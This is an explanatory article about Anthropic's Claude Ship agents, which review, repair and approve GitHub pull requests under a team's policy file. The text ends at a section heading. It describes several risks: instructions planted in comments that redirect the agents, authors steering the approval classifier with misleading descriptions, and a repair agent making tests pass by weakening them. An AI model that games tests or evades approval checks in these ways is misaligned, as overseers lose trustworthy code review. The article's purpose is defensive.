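# Claude Ship and AI approval of AI-written code

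## Pull requests, approval and what Anthropic launched

Claude Ship is a set of AI agents from Anthropic that review proposed changes to a team's software, repair them and, where the team's written policy allows, approve them. Anthropic released it in beta on 23 November 2026 for teams that keep their code on GitHub, the largest site for storing software and working on it together. Claude, the model behind the agents, also writes a great deal of code, so Claude Ship can approve changes that Claude wrote. Many software teams require someone other than the author to approve each change. A team that turns on Claude Ship has to decide how far to relax that rule, and for which changes.

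### The path of one small change

An online shop's invoices might round sales tax down instead of to the nearest cent, a bug that takes three lines of code and a new test to fix. The shop keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that records every version of every file. The software that records these versions is called source control. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic's Scion*, likens it to Google Drive, but specialized for program code. A developer, or a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code working for the developer, makes the fix on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version unchanged.

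When the fix looks right, the developer opens a pull request, which proposes a change to a shared code base so that others can check it before the team accepts it. Opening the pull request doesn't yet correct the shop's invoices. Its page on GitHub shows which lines the change removes and adds, and people and programs can comment there.

Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), the automatic builds and tests that run on every proposed change. For the tax fix, CI would build the shop's software and run all the existing tests and the new one. Programmers call a pull request "red" when something fails and "green" when everything passes. A failed build or test blocks a merge only if an administrator has made it a required check in GitHub.

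A colleague then reviews the three lines and asks whether refunds use the same rounding. They do, so the author adds a fourth line and CI runs again. Once satisfied, the colleague submits an approving review, which GitHub records and can count towards the approvals required to merge. A comment saying the code looks fine does not count towards them.

Merging a pull request means accepting it into the main version of the code. Busy repositories often use a merge queue, which runs the checks once more on the latest main version with the change applied, because two changes that pass separately can fail when combined. Releasing the new version to users is a separate step, which can follow minutes or weeks later. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang and two colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly cautious release process. After a merge, the Claude Code team keeps a change behind a flag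 (a switch that turns a feature on or off) while Anthropic's employees try it. The change then goes to users who take the latest version, and only later to those on the stable one.

If the tax fix turns out to be wrong, the team can revert it, which means undoing the change after it has been merged. Teams usually revert a change because it caused a fault, so they often track the share of merged changes they later revert as a rough measure of what got past their checks. This measure misses faults that nobody has noticed.

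### Approving, merging and releasing

Much of the confusion about Claude Ship comes from treating these last steps as one. To "ship" code usually means to release it to users, and the product's name suggests that meaning. The TechRadar article *Good news for AI coders* (Hale, 2026) says in its headline that Claude Ship can "even ship code fixes all on its own".

Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), gives a narrower description, in which the agents review pull requests, fix them and decide which are ready to merge. According to Anthropic's documentation for the deciding agent, *Claude Approvals*, that agent adds a check to the pull request, a comment with its reasons and, where the policy allows, an approving review. The merge happens in GitHub under rules the team sets there, and the release happens in whatever system the team uses to deploy software.

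A team can configure GitHub and its release system so that an approval from Claude leads to a merge and then a release with no further human decision. Where a GitHub rule requires one approval, Claude's approving review can be that approval. GitHub's optional auto-merge setting merges a pull request as soon as it meets its requirements, and some teams release every merge automatically. Hale's headline would be close to the truth for a team that does all of this, but the reason would be the team's configuration.

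Claude can also approve a change whose tests are failing. The approval policy cannot read CI results, so Anthropic tells teams to keep CI as a separate required check in GitHub.

### Why teams have wanted a second person

According to Wang, code review finds faults before they reach users and spreads knowledge of the code across the team. In the tax example, the colleague's question about refunds served the first purpose. The colleague also learned where the shop calculates rounding, and can now repair it when the author is on holiday.

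Reviewers could do both jobs by commenting, without any power to hold up a merge. Teams make approval compulsory partly because authors are badly placed to catch their own mistakes. Someone who misunderstands how refunds work will probably write a test with the same misunderstanding. Requiring a second person for every change also improves security, because no single account can alter the product alone, whether its owner is careless, dishonest or hacked. *Claude Ship*, an article for the German site KIberblick (Cornelißen, 2026), calls this the four-eyes principle, a common term in German business.

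Coding agents make that security reason more pressing. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes the threats that the company's security engineers design against. One is an agent that introduces a malicious change because an attacker has compromised it or planted instructions in something it read (prompt injection). Clinton also points out that human review has never been a reliable filter, since security bugs regularly ship in reviewed software.

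Wang goes further and calls whether a human read the code "an imprecise proxy" for what a team needs to know, which is how a change might fail and whether a person or a machine is better placed to notice. This is a reasonable argument about finding faults, since a senior engineer doesn't need to confirm that a spelling correction in a help page is safe. It works less well for spreading knowledge, which requires a person to read the code. If Claude both writes and approves the tax fix, the shop may get correct invoices but have nobody on staff who knows how the rounding works.

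### How review became the bottleneck

Anthropic says in the launch post that most teams want a person to approve every change, and that this is easy to keep up with when people write every line. At Anthropic, Claude writes about 80% of the code that the company merges, according to Clinton, and engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Wang puts Claude's share at about 90% for Claude Code, which has its own repository.

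In an October post on redesigning source control, Anthropic (2026) reported that its main repository, which holds most of the company's code, averaged around 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. If a person needed ten minutes to review each change, the May volume would require about 52 people reviewing for eight hours every day, and the September volume would require at least 625.

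That comparison somewhat overstates the growth, because the May figure is a monthly average while the September figure seems to match the busiest day on the company's chart. The chart, reproduced in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026), shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. A rise from 2,500 to 17,000 is still roughly sevenfold in a little over three months.

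The chart also shows that by mid-July almost none of these changes were still GitHub pull requests, because Anthropic had moved its main repository to its own review system. The figures are good evidence of how much code agents can produce, but they aren't a record of Claude Ship's work, since Claude Ship runs on GitHub.

Clinton says that once most developers were running several agents at a time, the team could move only as fast as humans could review. He cites Amdahl's law, the principle from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the slower parts limit the overall speed. Anthropic's October post instead identifies source control, builds and CI as the bottlenecks. The two accounts are consistent if review was the first bottleneck and the others emerged after Anthropic had handed most of the reviewing to machines.

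Wang says the Claude Code team eventually wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author, and with no rise in reverts or incidents. Some Anthropic codebases still require strict human approval, according to Clinton.

Few teams merge anywhere near this many changes. At the same ten minutes per review, a team that merges 20 changes a day would need a little over three hours of reviewing a day, which one or two people can manage. For a team of that size, the case for letting Claude approve changes has to depend on how long authors wait for a reviewer, or on how well Claude reviews, rather than on Anthropic's numbers.

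### From comments to approvals

AI tools went from commenting on pull requests to approving them in about nine months. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced Code Review, an agent that looks for faults in a pull request and posts what it finds. TechInformed's *Anthropic adds Code Review to Claude Code for enterprises* attributes the launch to pressure from enterprise customers. Anthropic's documentation page *Code Review* said then that findings would neither approve nor block a pull request, so a team's existing review process would stay intact.

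On 1 September, GitHub then introduced approvals by Copilot, its AI assistant. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The assessment alone does not count towards a merge. But if an administrator turns on approvals, which are in public preview and off by default, Copilot can submit one that counts towards the number a repository requires. Administrators can limit approvals to particular file paths. If someone pushes new commits after Copilot has approved, the approval lapses, as a human reviewer's would.

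Claude Ship followed on 23 November, and Cornelißen describes it as Anthropic catching up with GitHub. It consists of three agents:

- Code Review examines a pull request against the rest of the code base and posts its findings. It was already generally available.
- PR Steward, in beta, pushes fixes for failing CI, merge conflicts and review comments. Anthropic designed it not to approve or merge anything.
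- Claude Approvals, in beta, applies the team's approval policy, a file in the repository that says how many people each kind of change needs and where Claude may approve. It can post an approving review itself.

Anthropic also added a command, `/ship`, which is easy to confuse with the product. A developer types it in Claude Code to hand over one pull request. According to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), Claude commits the pending work, opens the pull request in the developer's name, reviews the code and fixes the problems it considers real. It then watches the pull request for up to seven days and deals with failing checks, conflicts and comments. It does not approve or merge the pull request. The command works even if no administrator has turned on any of the three agents, so developers may already be using part of Claude Ship at a company that has made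 no decision about it.

### Who can use it, and what it costs

Claude Ship is open to organizations on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans. Claude Approvals works on github.com, including GitHub Enterprise Cloud. According to Cornelißen, PR Steward also runs on connected GitHub Enterprise Server installations, which companies host themselves. Cornelißen found no mention of GitLab, a rival of GitHub.

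Organizations cannot use Claude Approvals if they have Zero Data Retention (Anthropic does not keep their data), the configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or encryption keys that they manage themselves. Anthropic adds that organizations with its Access Transparency settings or its settings for FERPA, the US law on student records, cannot start Approvals either. Cornelißen notes that the first three exclusions apply to all of Claude Ship, which shuts out many of the teams that are most careful with their data.

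Anthropic charges by the token, the unit of text that a model processes, on top of the plan's normal allowance, with no fixed price per review. When Code Review was still in preview, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* put the average at $15 to $25, depending on the size and complexity of the pull request. Cornelißen reports that PR Steward has no spending limit unless someone sets one, and that its agents keep running and incurring charges even if an organization switches off its usage credits.

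Enterprise customers can claim between $10,000 and $50,000 in free credit until 15 January 2027, but it expires 30 days after they claim it. This short period conflicts a little with the advice on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Ship*, to add one agent at a time and begin with a single repository. The credit may well expire before a team that follows this advice has learned whether to trust Claude's approvals.

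More people may also be able to decide to start than a manager would expect. An Owner, the top administrative role in a Claude organization, has to switch on Claude Ship in the organization's settings, according to Cornelißen. But Anthropic says that once the prerequisites are in place, anyone who can merge a policy file into a repository's main branch can turn on Claude Approvals for that repository. An Owner can turn Approvals off for the whole organization, and it stays off even if someone merges a policy file later.

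## How Claude reviews and repairs a change

Anthropic advises teams to start with Code Review, which comments on code but doesn't change it, and to add PR Steward later. Once PR Steward pushes fixes, the pull request is no longer entirely the author's work, and the author can easily lose track of what is in it.

### What happens during a review

A pull request contains commits, which are saved sets of edits that the author uploads to GitHub in a push. An administrator sets Code Review to run once when someone opens a pull request, again after every push, or only on request. Anyone with write access to the repository can request a review by commenting `@claude review`.

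Several agents then read the changed lines together with the surrounding code. According to Anthropic's documentation, each agent looks for a different class of problem, such as logic errors or security vulnerabilities. They need the surrounding code because many faults don't show in the changed lines alone. In the sales tax example, the three corrected lines look fine, but code in another file still rounds refunds down.

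Other agents then try to refute each finding by checking it against what the code does. If an agent reports that refunds round down, a verifying agent might trace the refund code and discover that it uses the corrected function. Code Review would then drop the finding. On the Claude Code team, several verifiers vote on each finding, according to Wang.

This step spares authors a lot of false alarms, but it can discard real faults that are hard to prove. According to Qodex, which sells a rival review product, the open-source plugin behind Anthropic's local review command gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100 and drops anything under 80. The author would never see a real fault that scored 70. The cloud service may use a different threshold, or none.

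Code Review then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings and posts each one as a comment on the relevant line. The comment describes the problem, what triggers it and how to fix it, and the author can expand a note on how Claude verified it. An "Important" finding is a bug worth fixing before the merge, a "Nit" is a minor point, and a "Pre-existing" finding is a bug that was in the code before this change. The whole process takes 20 minutes on average.

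By default, Code Review looks for bugs that would break the product in use and ignores formatting and missing tests. A team can change this in `REVIEW.md`, for example by requiring a test for every new feature or telling Claude to skip certain folders. Anthropic's documentation lists branches written by machines among the common things to skip. That probably makes sense for a bot that only updates version numbers, but on a team where Claude writes most of the code, a loosely worded rule could exempt most changes from review.

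Code Review also adds a check to the pull request, but the check always finishes as "neutral", so even an Important finding doesn't block a merge. A team that wants to block merges has to write its own CI step that reads the number of findings. Wang's team blocks merges on open findings and also runs a separate security review, so a customer who only switches on Code Review gets fewer safeguards than Anthropic uses for Claude Code.

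The entry is also neutral when a review fails, times out or never starts because the organization has reached its spending cap. The entry's title or a comment on the pull request gives the reason, but someone who only glances at the list could mistake an unreviewed change for a clean one.

### Quick, Standard and Deep

Each repository has one of three review levels. Qodex describes Quick as the lightest and cheapest, Standard as the default, and Deep as the most thorough and expensive. Anthropic described Code Review as "built for depth, not speed" when it launched the product in March, so Quick is something of a departure.

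Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a price for each level. Its only figure is still the average of $15 to $25 per review. Reviews cost more when the code base is large or there are many findings to verify.

How often reviews run may affect cost more than the level does. At the published average, a team that opens 20 pull requests a day would pay $300 to $500 a day to review each one once. Reviewing after every push, with three pushes per pull request, would raise that to between $900 and $1,500 a day, or roughly $19,000 to $31,500 over a month of 21 working days.

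On its product page, Anthropic recommends setting a monthly spending limit and watching the average cost per review on the first repository before adding more. Standard is a sensible starting level. Quick suits repositories where mistakes are easy to undo and a colleague will read the change anyway, such as internal tools. Deep is easier to justify for payments or login code, and wherever the team plans to let Claude approve changes.

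A team can also test whether Deep is worth the extra money. It could take ten changes that it later had to revert, reopen them in a copy of the repository as it was before the reverts, and review each at two levels. At the average price this would cost $300 to $500, and the team would learn which level finds the faults that led to the reverts.

The review level applies to a whole repository, so a risky change in a Quick repository gets a Quick review. To compensate, the author can run `/code-review` in Claude Code with a higher effort setting. According to Osmani, low effort reports only the findings Claude is most sure of, while higher settings report more, including some doubtful ones.

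### What PR Steward does to a pull request

PR Steward acts on failing CI, merge conflicts and review comments, whether the comments come from Code Review, another company's review tool or a colleague. A merge conflict occurs when GitHub can't automatically combine the pull request with changes to the main version. PR Steward also keeps the pull request up to date as the main version changes. It runs in the cloud, so it keeps working after the author closes their laptop.

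Some teams had already built something similar. Anthropic's course page *AI in the PR review loop* describes custom commands that collect unresolved comments and failing checks, address them and push the changes. The loop ends when the pull request passes its checks and only needs approval from a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code.

PR Steward pushes its fixes straight to the author's branch. After every push it posts a comment that explains what it changed and how to undo it. The author therefore learns of a fix after it is in the pull request, and it stays there unless the author removes it. A developer can direct the work by commenting `@claude` with an instruction, such as "leave the test alone and fix the rounding", or end it with `@claude stop`. In Manual mode PR Steward waits until a developer comments `@claude steward`. Anthropic recommends starting in this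 mode and switching to automatic once the team trusts PR Steward.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, writes that PR Steward does not approve or merge pull requests. Anthropic says it is "designed not to", which is slightly weaker and better to plan around. The product page tells teams to require the approvals they want through branch protection, GitHub's rules about what has to happen before a merge. Those rules still apply if PR Steward does not work as designed.

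Little outside evidence exists so far on how good the repairs are. An executive at Carvana, an online car dealer, says teams in its pilot spend less time working through review feedback. An engineering director at the Canadian telecoms company TELUS says that in many cases Code Review found a real problem before a human reviewer arrived, and PR Steward helped fix it. Both statements appear on Anthropic's product page, without numbers.

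### The /ship command

A developer can get much the same service for a single pull request by typing `/ship` in their own Claude Code session. Osmani explains that Claude first commits pending changes as if the developer had run `git add -A`, which includes every changed file that the repository isn't set to ignore. A half-finished experiment can therefore end up in the pull request along with the intended fix. Osmani suggests running `git status` before `/ship` to check which files have changed. Claude also announces the commit beforehand, and pressing Esc cancels it.

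Claude won't commit files whose names suggest they contain passwords or keys, or files that set rules, including `REVIEW.md` and anything in the `.github` folder. Teams usually define their CI checks in that folder, so a developer who changes the checks has to commit the change by hand. In a public repository, Claude doesn't commit any pending changes.

While it watches the pull request, Claude reads comments from the developer, from people with write access and from Anthropic's own GitHub app. It ignores other bots unless the developer names them, and it checks what they claim against the code before acting. These limits make it harder for a stranger to influence Claude by planting instructions in a comment, one of the threats Clinton describes.

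Code Review may still find problems after a clean result from `/ship`. The local review that `/ship` runs doesn't read `REVIEW.md`, so it misses any rules the team has written there. If Code Review has already examined the latest commit, `/ship` skips its own review and uses that review instead. Claude also decides which findings are valid enough to fix, so a finding shown to the developer may not lead to a change. According to Pogorelec, whether the result can merge depends on the developer's permissions and the repository's branch rules.

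GitHub names the developer as the pull request's author even if Claude wrote all the code.

### One pull request from start to finish

Anthropic's published example of Claude Ship is an easy case. According to Pogorelec, Claude corrected a misleading page of documentation, Code Review found no blocking issues, a documentation reviewer approved the change, and the pull request merged that evening after passing Claude Approvals. A change that needs repairs is a more useful example.

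Suppose the online shop wants to offer free shipping on orders of $50 or more. Maya, a developer there, writes the rule and a test for it, and opens a pull request with one commit. The repository is set to run Code Review once per pull request and to let PR Steward start on its own. Maya then moves on to other work.

CI fails a few minutes later. An older test places an $80 order to Canada and expects a $15 shipping charge, but the new rule makes shipping free. PR Steward limits the rule to domestic addresses and pushes a second commit, and the test passes.

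Meanwhile, Code Review has been examining Maya's original commit. It posts one Important finding: the rule uses the total before discounts, so a customer who applies a $20 coupon to a $60 order pays $40 and still gets free shipping. PR Steward changes the rule to use the discounted total and pushes a third commit. All the tests pass, and the pull request is green.

| Commit | Written by | Change | CI | Code Review | Maya |
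|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maya | Free shipping from $50, with a test | Ran, one test failed | Read it, one finding | Wrote it |
| 2 | PR Steward | Domestic addresses only | Ran, all passed | Has not read it | Has not read it |
| 3 | PR Steward | Uses the total after discounts | Ran, all passed | Has not read it | Has not read it |

Both of Claude's fixes are reasonable, but the third commit may still be wrong. The shop's advertising might promise free shipping on any $50 order, with or without a coupon. No test covers this, because it is a business decision that nobody wrote down. Maya might have known to ask the marketing team, but she hasn't seen the question.

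If the repository had run Code Review after every push, Claude would also have reviewed the second and third commits, at about three times the cost. That might have caught a coding error in one of the repairs. It would have been less likely to catch the coupon problem, since the third commit does exactly what the first review recommended.

Authors will often be in Maya's position, because the product is meant to let them leave. Osmani, who works this way, likes coming back to a pull request that an agent has already updated. Maya can remedy the problem with little effort if, before the merge, she reads everything that anyone has pushed since her own last commit. She can use PR Steward's comments to find where to look, but they are Claude's summaries of its own work, so she should read the code as well. If the repository merges changes automatically, the merge may happen before she can read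 them.

### How the steps go wrong

False findings were mostly a nuisance when a person had to act on them, because an author who disagreed could close the comment. With PR Steward running, a false finding can lead to an unnecessary code change, which can introduce a new fault. The best warning sign is the share of findings that people close without changing anything, or of fixes that they undo. Authors can rate each finding with a thumbs up or down, but the ratings don't affect the pull request. Anthropic uses them to tune its reviewer. For a team with many false findings, Anthropic suggests a rule in `REVIEW.md` that any claim about how the code behaves must cite a specific file and line.

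A bad repair is harder to spot when it makes a test pass without fixing the fault. In Maya's pull request, PR Steward could have edited the Canadian test to expect free shipping. CI would still have passed, and the shop would have started paying to send parcels abroad. Sometimes changing the test is correct because the team has changed what the software should do, so a ban on editing tests would block some correct repairs. A person should look at any repair that deletes, skips or loosens a test, especially if the commit changes nothing else. Code Review may not flag such a commit, because it doesn't report missing tests by default. A team can instruct it in `REVIEW.md` to treat every weakened test as Important.

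Repairs to merge conflicts deserve similar care. If Maya and a colleague have both edited the shipping rule, PR Steward has to decide how to combine their work, and it could drop the colleague's change without breaking any test.

Code Review and PR Steward can also trigger each other repeatedly. A fix triggers a new review, the review produces new findings, and PR Steward pushes another fix. Anthropic's documentation mentions that a one-line fix could reach its seventh round on style alone, and suggests a rule that reviews after the first should report only Important findings. Mercer's *Claude Code Keeps Replying to Its Own PR Comments* describes a more basic loop in an earlier Claude Code tool for monitoring pull requests, which treated its own replies as new feedback and could respond with further comments or commits. PR Steward may or may not have the same bug, but either loop would leave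 a small pull request with many commits from Claude. A developer who sees one should comment `@claude stop` and read the code.

Each extra round costs money, so a rising average cost per pull request is often the first sign of a loop. Anthropic's analytics dashboard may not show the full amount, because its breakdown by repository uses list prices and covers only reviews that Claude posted on a pull request. The invoice is safer to watch. Administrators can set monthly limits for both agents, and should especially do so for PR Steward, which has none by default, according to Cornelißen. When Code Review reaches its limit, it skips reviews, but people can still merge. A team with a tight limit needs someone to watch for the budget message, or late in the month it may merge code that Claude hasn't reviewed.

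## Writing the policy that lets Claude approve

Code Review comments on a pull request and PR Steward pushes fixes to it, but only people or, where the team's approval policy allows, Claude Approvals can approve it. The team writes the policy in `.claude/approvals.yml`, a text file in the repository that uses YAML, a plain format for settings that many development tools use.

Anthropic compares the policy to "a smarter CODEOWNERS file". CODEOWNERS is a GitHub file that lists who is responsible for each part of the code, so that GitHub can request a review from the right people. An approval policy can also set how many people must approve a change, depending on what the change contains, and can let Claude approve it.

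### How Claude Approvals reaches a decision

Claude Approvals first reads the policy on the repository's default branch, which is usually the main version of the code. It finds the rules that match the files in the pull request and, if several match, applies the strictest. It then counts the people who have approved, normally including the author.

The result appears on the pull request as a check, with a title such as "Waiting on human review from any person (1/2)". Claude adds a comment explaining the result and, if the policy allows, posts an approving review as `claude[bot]`.

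Because Approvals uses the policy on the default branch, authors can't loosen the rules and benefit from the change in the same pull request. If Maya, the developer at the online shop, edited the policy in a pull request that also changed the billing code, Approvals would still apply the old policy. *policy-bot*, an older open-source program that the software company Palantir first released, also takes its approval rules from the branch that a pull request targets.

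According to Cornelißen, Claude can approve a change only if every matching rule permits it. It never approves a change to a file that no rule covers, such as one in a folder the team forgot to write a rule for.

Claude's approval doesn't necessarily mean that Claude has studied the code and found it sound. Approvals applies the policy, and a rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a code review, as Anthropic points out. Unless the policy makes Claude's approval depend on a review, Claude can approve a change that no person or model has examined.

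### The parts of a rule

Each rule has a `purpose`, which explains in a sentence why the rule exists, and `paths`, which lists the files it covers. In `paths`, `**` means every file and `docs/**` means everything in the `docs` folder. The rule's `verdict` sets how many people a change to those files needs and what Claude may do.

The policy's `seats` value sets how many people a change needs. An author with write access to the repository fills one seat by opening the pull request, so `seats: 2` requires one colleague as well, and `seats: 1` requires nobody else.

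This is easy to get wrong because GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so a GitHub rule that requires one approval always involves someone or something other than the author. A manager who copies that number into the approval policy, where authors can fill a seat, unintentionally removes the requirement for a second person. To keep it, the team can exclude authors from the seat. Cornelißen gives the syntax, in which "!" means "not": `seats: [{ count: 1, from: [humans, "!pr/authors"] }]`.

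Claude has three settings. With `approves`, it may post an approving review. With `comments`, it explains what the policy requires but leaves approval to people. With `blocks`, it holds up the change, which a team might want for a folder that nobody should change during the holiday sales. None of these settings can stop a merge unless an administrator has made Claude Approvals a required check in GitHub.

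A rule can also have an `advisory` line, which can keep Code Review running automatically. Once a policy covers every file in a pull request, Code Review usually stops reviewing that pull request automatically, unless a matching rule mentions `claude/code_review`. A team that relies on Code Review could therefore lose its automatic reviews by adding a policy. In *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用* (roughly, "observe mode does not mean zero side effects"), posted on a Taiwanese programming forum, a developer who goes by ryanvale (2026) recommends adding `advisory: [claude/code_review]` to the rules that cover those files.

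### A policy with three rules

Suppose the online shop keeps its help pages in `docs`, most of its program in `src`, and anything that calculates or charges money in `billing`. It wants Claude to approve changes to the help pages, one colleague to look at ordinary code, and two colleagues to look at billing. This policy does that:

```yaml
version: 1
mode: enforce
rules:
  - purpose: "Help pages need only their author, and Claude may approve."
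    paths: ["docs/**"]
    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 1 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
  - purpose: "Ordinary code takes the author and a colleague."
    paths: ["src/**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
  - purpose: "Billing takes two people besides the author."
    paths: ["billing/**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: [{ count: 2, from: [humans, "!pr/authors"] }] }
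    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

The layout follows the example policy in Anthropic's documentation, and the billing seats follow the syntax that Cornelißen gives. Maya now opens three pull requests.

| Pull request | Folders it changes | Matching rules | People required | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the deadline on the returns page | `docs` | Help pages | One, who can be Maya | May approve |
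| Free shipping from $50 | `src` | Ordinary code | Two, one of whom can be Maya | Comments only |
| Fix tax rounding and explain it on a help page | `billing` and `docs` | Billing, help pages | Two besides Maya | Comments only |

The policy requires only one person for the returns page, and Maya fills that role by opening the pull request, so Claude posts an approving review. If GitHub requires one approval, Claude's review can supply it, and the page can then merge even though Maya is the only person who has read it.

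On the free shipping change, Maya again fills one seat, but the check requires two. It passes once her colleague Tom submits an approving review. Tom's review is also the one GitHub counts, since Claude hasn't posted any.

The tax fix matches two rules. The rule for help pages would let Claude approve it, but the billing rule doesn't, and both must allow it. An approving review covers a whole pull request, so Claude can't approve only the help page. Maya has to find two colleagues to review everything, including the new paragraph on the help page. If she wants the paragraph online sooner, she can move it to its own pull request.

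The shop's second rule names folders instead of using `paths: ["**"]`, which would also match every help page and, as the stricter rule, stop Claude from approving any of them. A general rule with exceptions for help pages and billing would work in a CODEOWNERS file, because GitHub uses the last line that matches. Naming folders leaves some files without a rule, such as the list of outside libraries in the repository's top folder. Claude won't approve changes to those files, but the shop should still add a rule for them so that the policy also sets how many people must approve them.

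Rules based on folders miss relevant code kept outside those folders. If the function that rounds sales tax is in `src/utils`, the billing rule doesn't cover it, and a change that affects every invoice needs approval from only one colleague. Before writing a policy, a team should look for code like this and either move it or list it by name.

### Conditions and classifiers

The shop may later want a rule to depend on more than the folder, so a rule can have a condition in a field named `if` or `override`. Some conditions use facts about the pull request. *Should AI Approve Your Pull Requests?* (Mawer, 2026), an engineer's review of the product, mentions `pr/diff_lines` for the number of lines changed, `pr/authors` for the people who wrote the change, and `pr/base` for the branch it would merge into.

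These facts come out the same every time and anyone can check them, but they are a crude guide to risk. Changing a tax rate from 0.08 to 0.8 deletes only one character, yet it raises the tax from 8% to 80%. Authors can also stay under a line limit by splitting a large change into several small pull requests, sometimes for good reasons.

Other conditions use a classifier, which is a model's answer to a fixed question about the change. Teams can write their own questions in ordinary language and keep them in the `.claude/classifiers/` folder. The shop could ask whether a change affects what a customer pays. Unlike a rule about folders, a good classifier would then catch a change to the rounding function whichever folder it's in.

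A policy can also use Code Review's result as a condition, written as `claude/code_review = pass`. Code Review's own check on GitHub always finishes as "neutral", so this condition is a useful way to let its findings affect who has to approve. It can also be expensive. According to ryanvale, it may start a paid review when the pull request opens and after every push, whereas the `advisory` line by itself follows the team's existing Code Review settings.

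Conditions can't use CI results, so the shop's tests have to remain a separate required check.

A classifier can be wrong, and the author of a pull request can influence it. Mawer quotes Anthropic's warning that an author's text "can steer a classifier's answer" and so lower the requirements the pull request must meet. For example, someone might describe a checkout change that affects prices as a routine cleanup, and the classifier might treat it as one. A coding agent that has picked up planted instructions could write the same description without the author intending it.

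Mawer therefore proposes letting classifiers add reviewers but never remove them. This is easy to do, because the strictest rule applies. The shop could keep requiring two people for all ordinary code, and add a rule that requires a third when a classifier finds that a change affects prices. If the classifier raises a false alarm, someone spends a few minutes on an unnecessary review. If it misses a risky change, the change still needs two people.

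The drawback is that a clean review could then never be grounds for Claude to approve ordinary code, which takes up most of the reviewing time. Anthropic's documentation suggests a looser use, in which changes to test fixtures (sample data for automatic tests) need only one person's approval once Code Review passes. That seems reasonable for fixtures, because customers never use them. For billing or login code, Mawer's rule is better. Anthropic similarly advises requiring a person for important paths "in a rule that reads no classifier".

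### Observe mode and enforce mode

A policy runs in either enforce mode or observe mode. In enforce mode, Approvals applies the policy. In observe mode, Approvals only reports what the policy would decide, Claude doesn't approve anything, and the check's title starts with "(observe mode)". Anthropic recommends starting in observe mode and switching to enforce mode once the policy's decisions match those of the team's reviewers.

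A policy with no `mode` line runs in enforce mode, which is an odd default because the product's maker advises starting with observe. A team that wants to follow that advice has to write `mode: observe`. If it leaves the line out, Claude may approve changes from the first day.

In observe mode the check usually finishes as neutral, and GitHub treats neutral as a pass. A green list of checks therefore doesn't mean that the pull request has met the policy, and the people running a trial should read the check's title and Claude's comment. There are some exceptions, which ryanvale collected from Anthropic's documentation rather than from a trial:

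- If a pull request edits the policy or a classifier, the check may wait for a person, who can be the author. If the edit breaks the file, the check fails.
- If the policy on the default branch is unusable, the check fails on every pull request until someone repairs it.
- If the check's title is "Withheld", Approvals isn't giving a pass, and the check's summary explains why.
- If a pull request targets some other branch, there is usually no check at all. An urgent fix to an older release might be one example.

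Even in observe mode, Approvals can start to incur charges as soon as the policy is on the default branch, because the classifiers and any reviews the policy requires still run. Switching from enforce back to observe doesn't end these charges. ryanvale also warns against treating PR Steward's spending limit as a budget for Approvals. Someone should agree to watch the bill before the trial starts.

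### Who can start it, change it and stop it

To start Approvals, an Owner has to switch on Claude Ship, and someone with permission to merge has to merge a policy file. A repository administrator has to require the check in GitHub to make it binding. According to Osmani, a team sets the decision to merge in its branch protections and, if it adopts one, its policy file.

A developer could merge a policy that lets Claude approve before the administrator has required the check in GitHub. If GitHub already requires one approval, Claude's review can meet that requirement, while the policy's two-person rule for billing can't block a merge. It's safer to require the check when the team switches to enforce mode.

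Changing the policy is easier than it should be, although Claude won't approve such a change by itself. Mawer says Approvals always requires a person to approve edits to policy files, classifiers, CODEOWNERS, the `REVIEW.md` file in the top folder, and a few kinds of file that affect how Git, the version control program, handles other files. But according to the documentation, teams shouldn't count on protection for anything else, and Mawer notes that the list leaves out `.github/`, the folder with the CI checks.

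When a pull request edits the policy, the required person may be its author. Maya could loosen the policy in one pull request and use the looser version in her next. *Anthropic's Claude Ship Can Now Approve Pull Requests* (KBY Technologies news desk, 2026) advises treating the policy as security-sensitive and having a code owner review every change to it. Any team that lets Claude approve changes should do this, which takes one line in CODEOWNERS and a GitHub rule that requires code owners to approve.

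To switch Approvals off, an Owner should follow Anthropic's procedure rather than delete the file or change the mode, according to ryanvale. The team should then see whether its GitHub settings still require the Claude Approvals check. If they do, pull requests may be stuck waiting for a result that never comes.

### How Copilot's approvals work

According to GitHub, administrators control Copilot's approvals at three levels. Enterprise administrators can keep approvals off everywhere or let each organization decide. Organization administrators can turn them on or off for all their repositories, choose particular ones, or leave the choice to each repository's administrators. Repository administrators can turn approvals on or off, if the higher levels permit it, and choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

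By default, Copilot only gives a non-binding assessment. Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben* ("Copilot may now approve pull requests"), considers the feature better designed than the headlines suggest, but advises teams to talk to someone outside the development team before turning approvals on.

The two products also use a model's judgment differently. Where an administrator has allowed it, Copilot reviews the change and decides whether to approve it. With Claude Approvals, the team's rules determine approval, and a model's judgment matters only if a rule includes a classifier or the result of a review. The shop can therefore predict whether Claude will approve a change to a help page, but can't know whether Copilot will until it has reviewed the change. However, Copilot has at least reviewed every change it approves.

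Copilot's settings don't include seats. GitHub's ordinary rules set the number of approvals required, and Copilot's approval counts toward that number. A team that now requires one approval and wants a colleague to keep looking at every change would have to require two.

### A file in the repository or an administrator's switch

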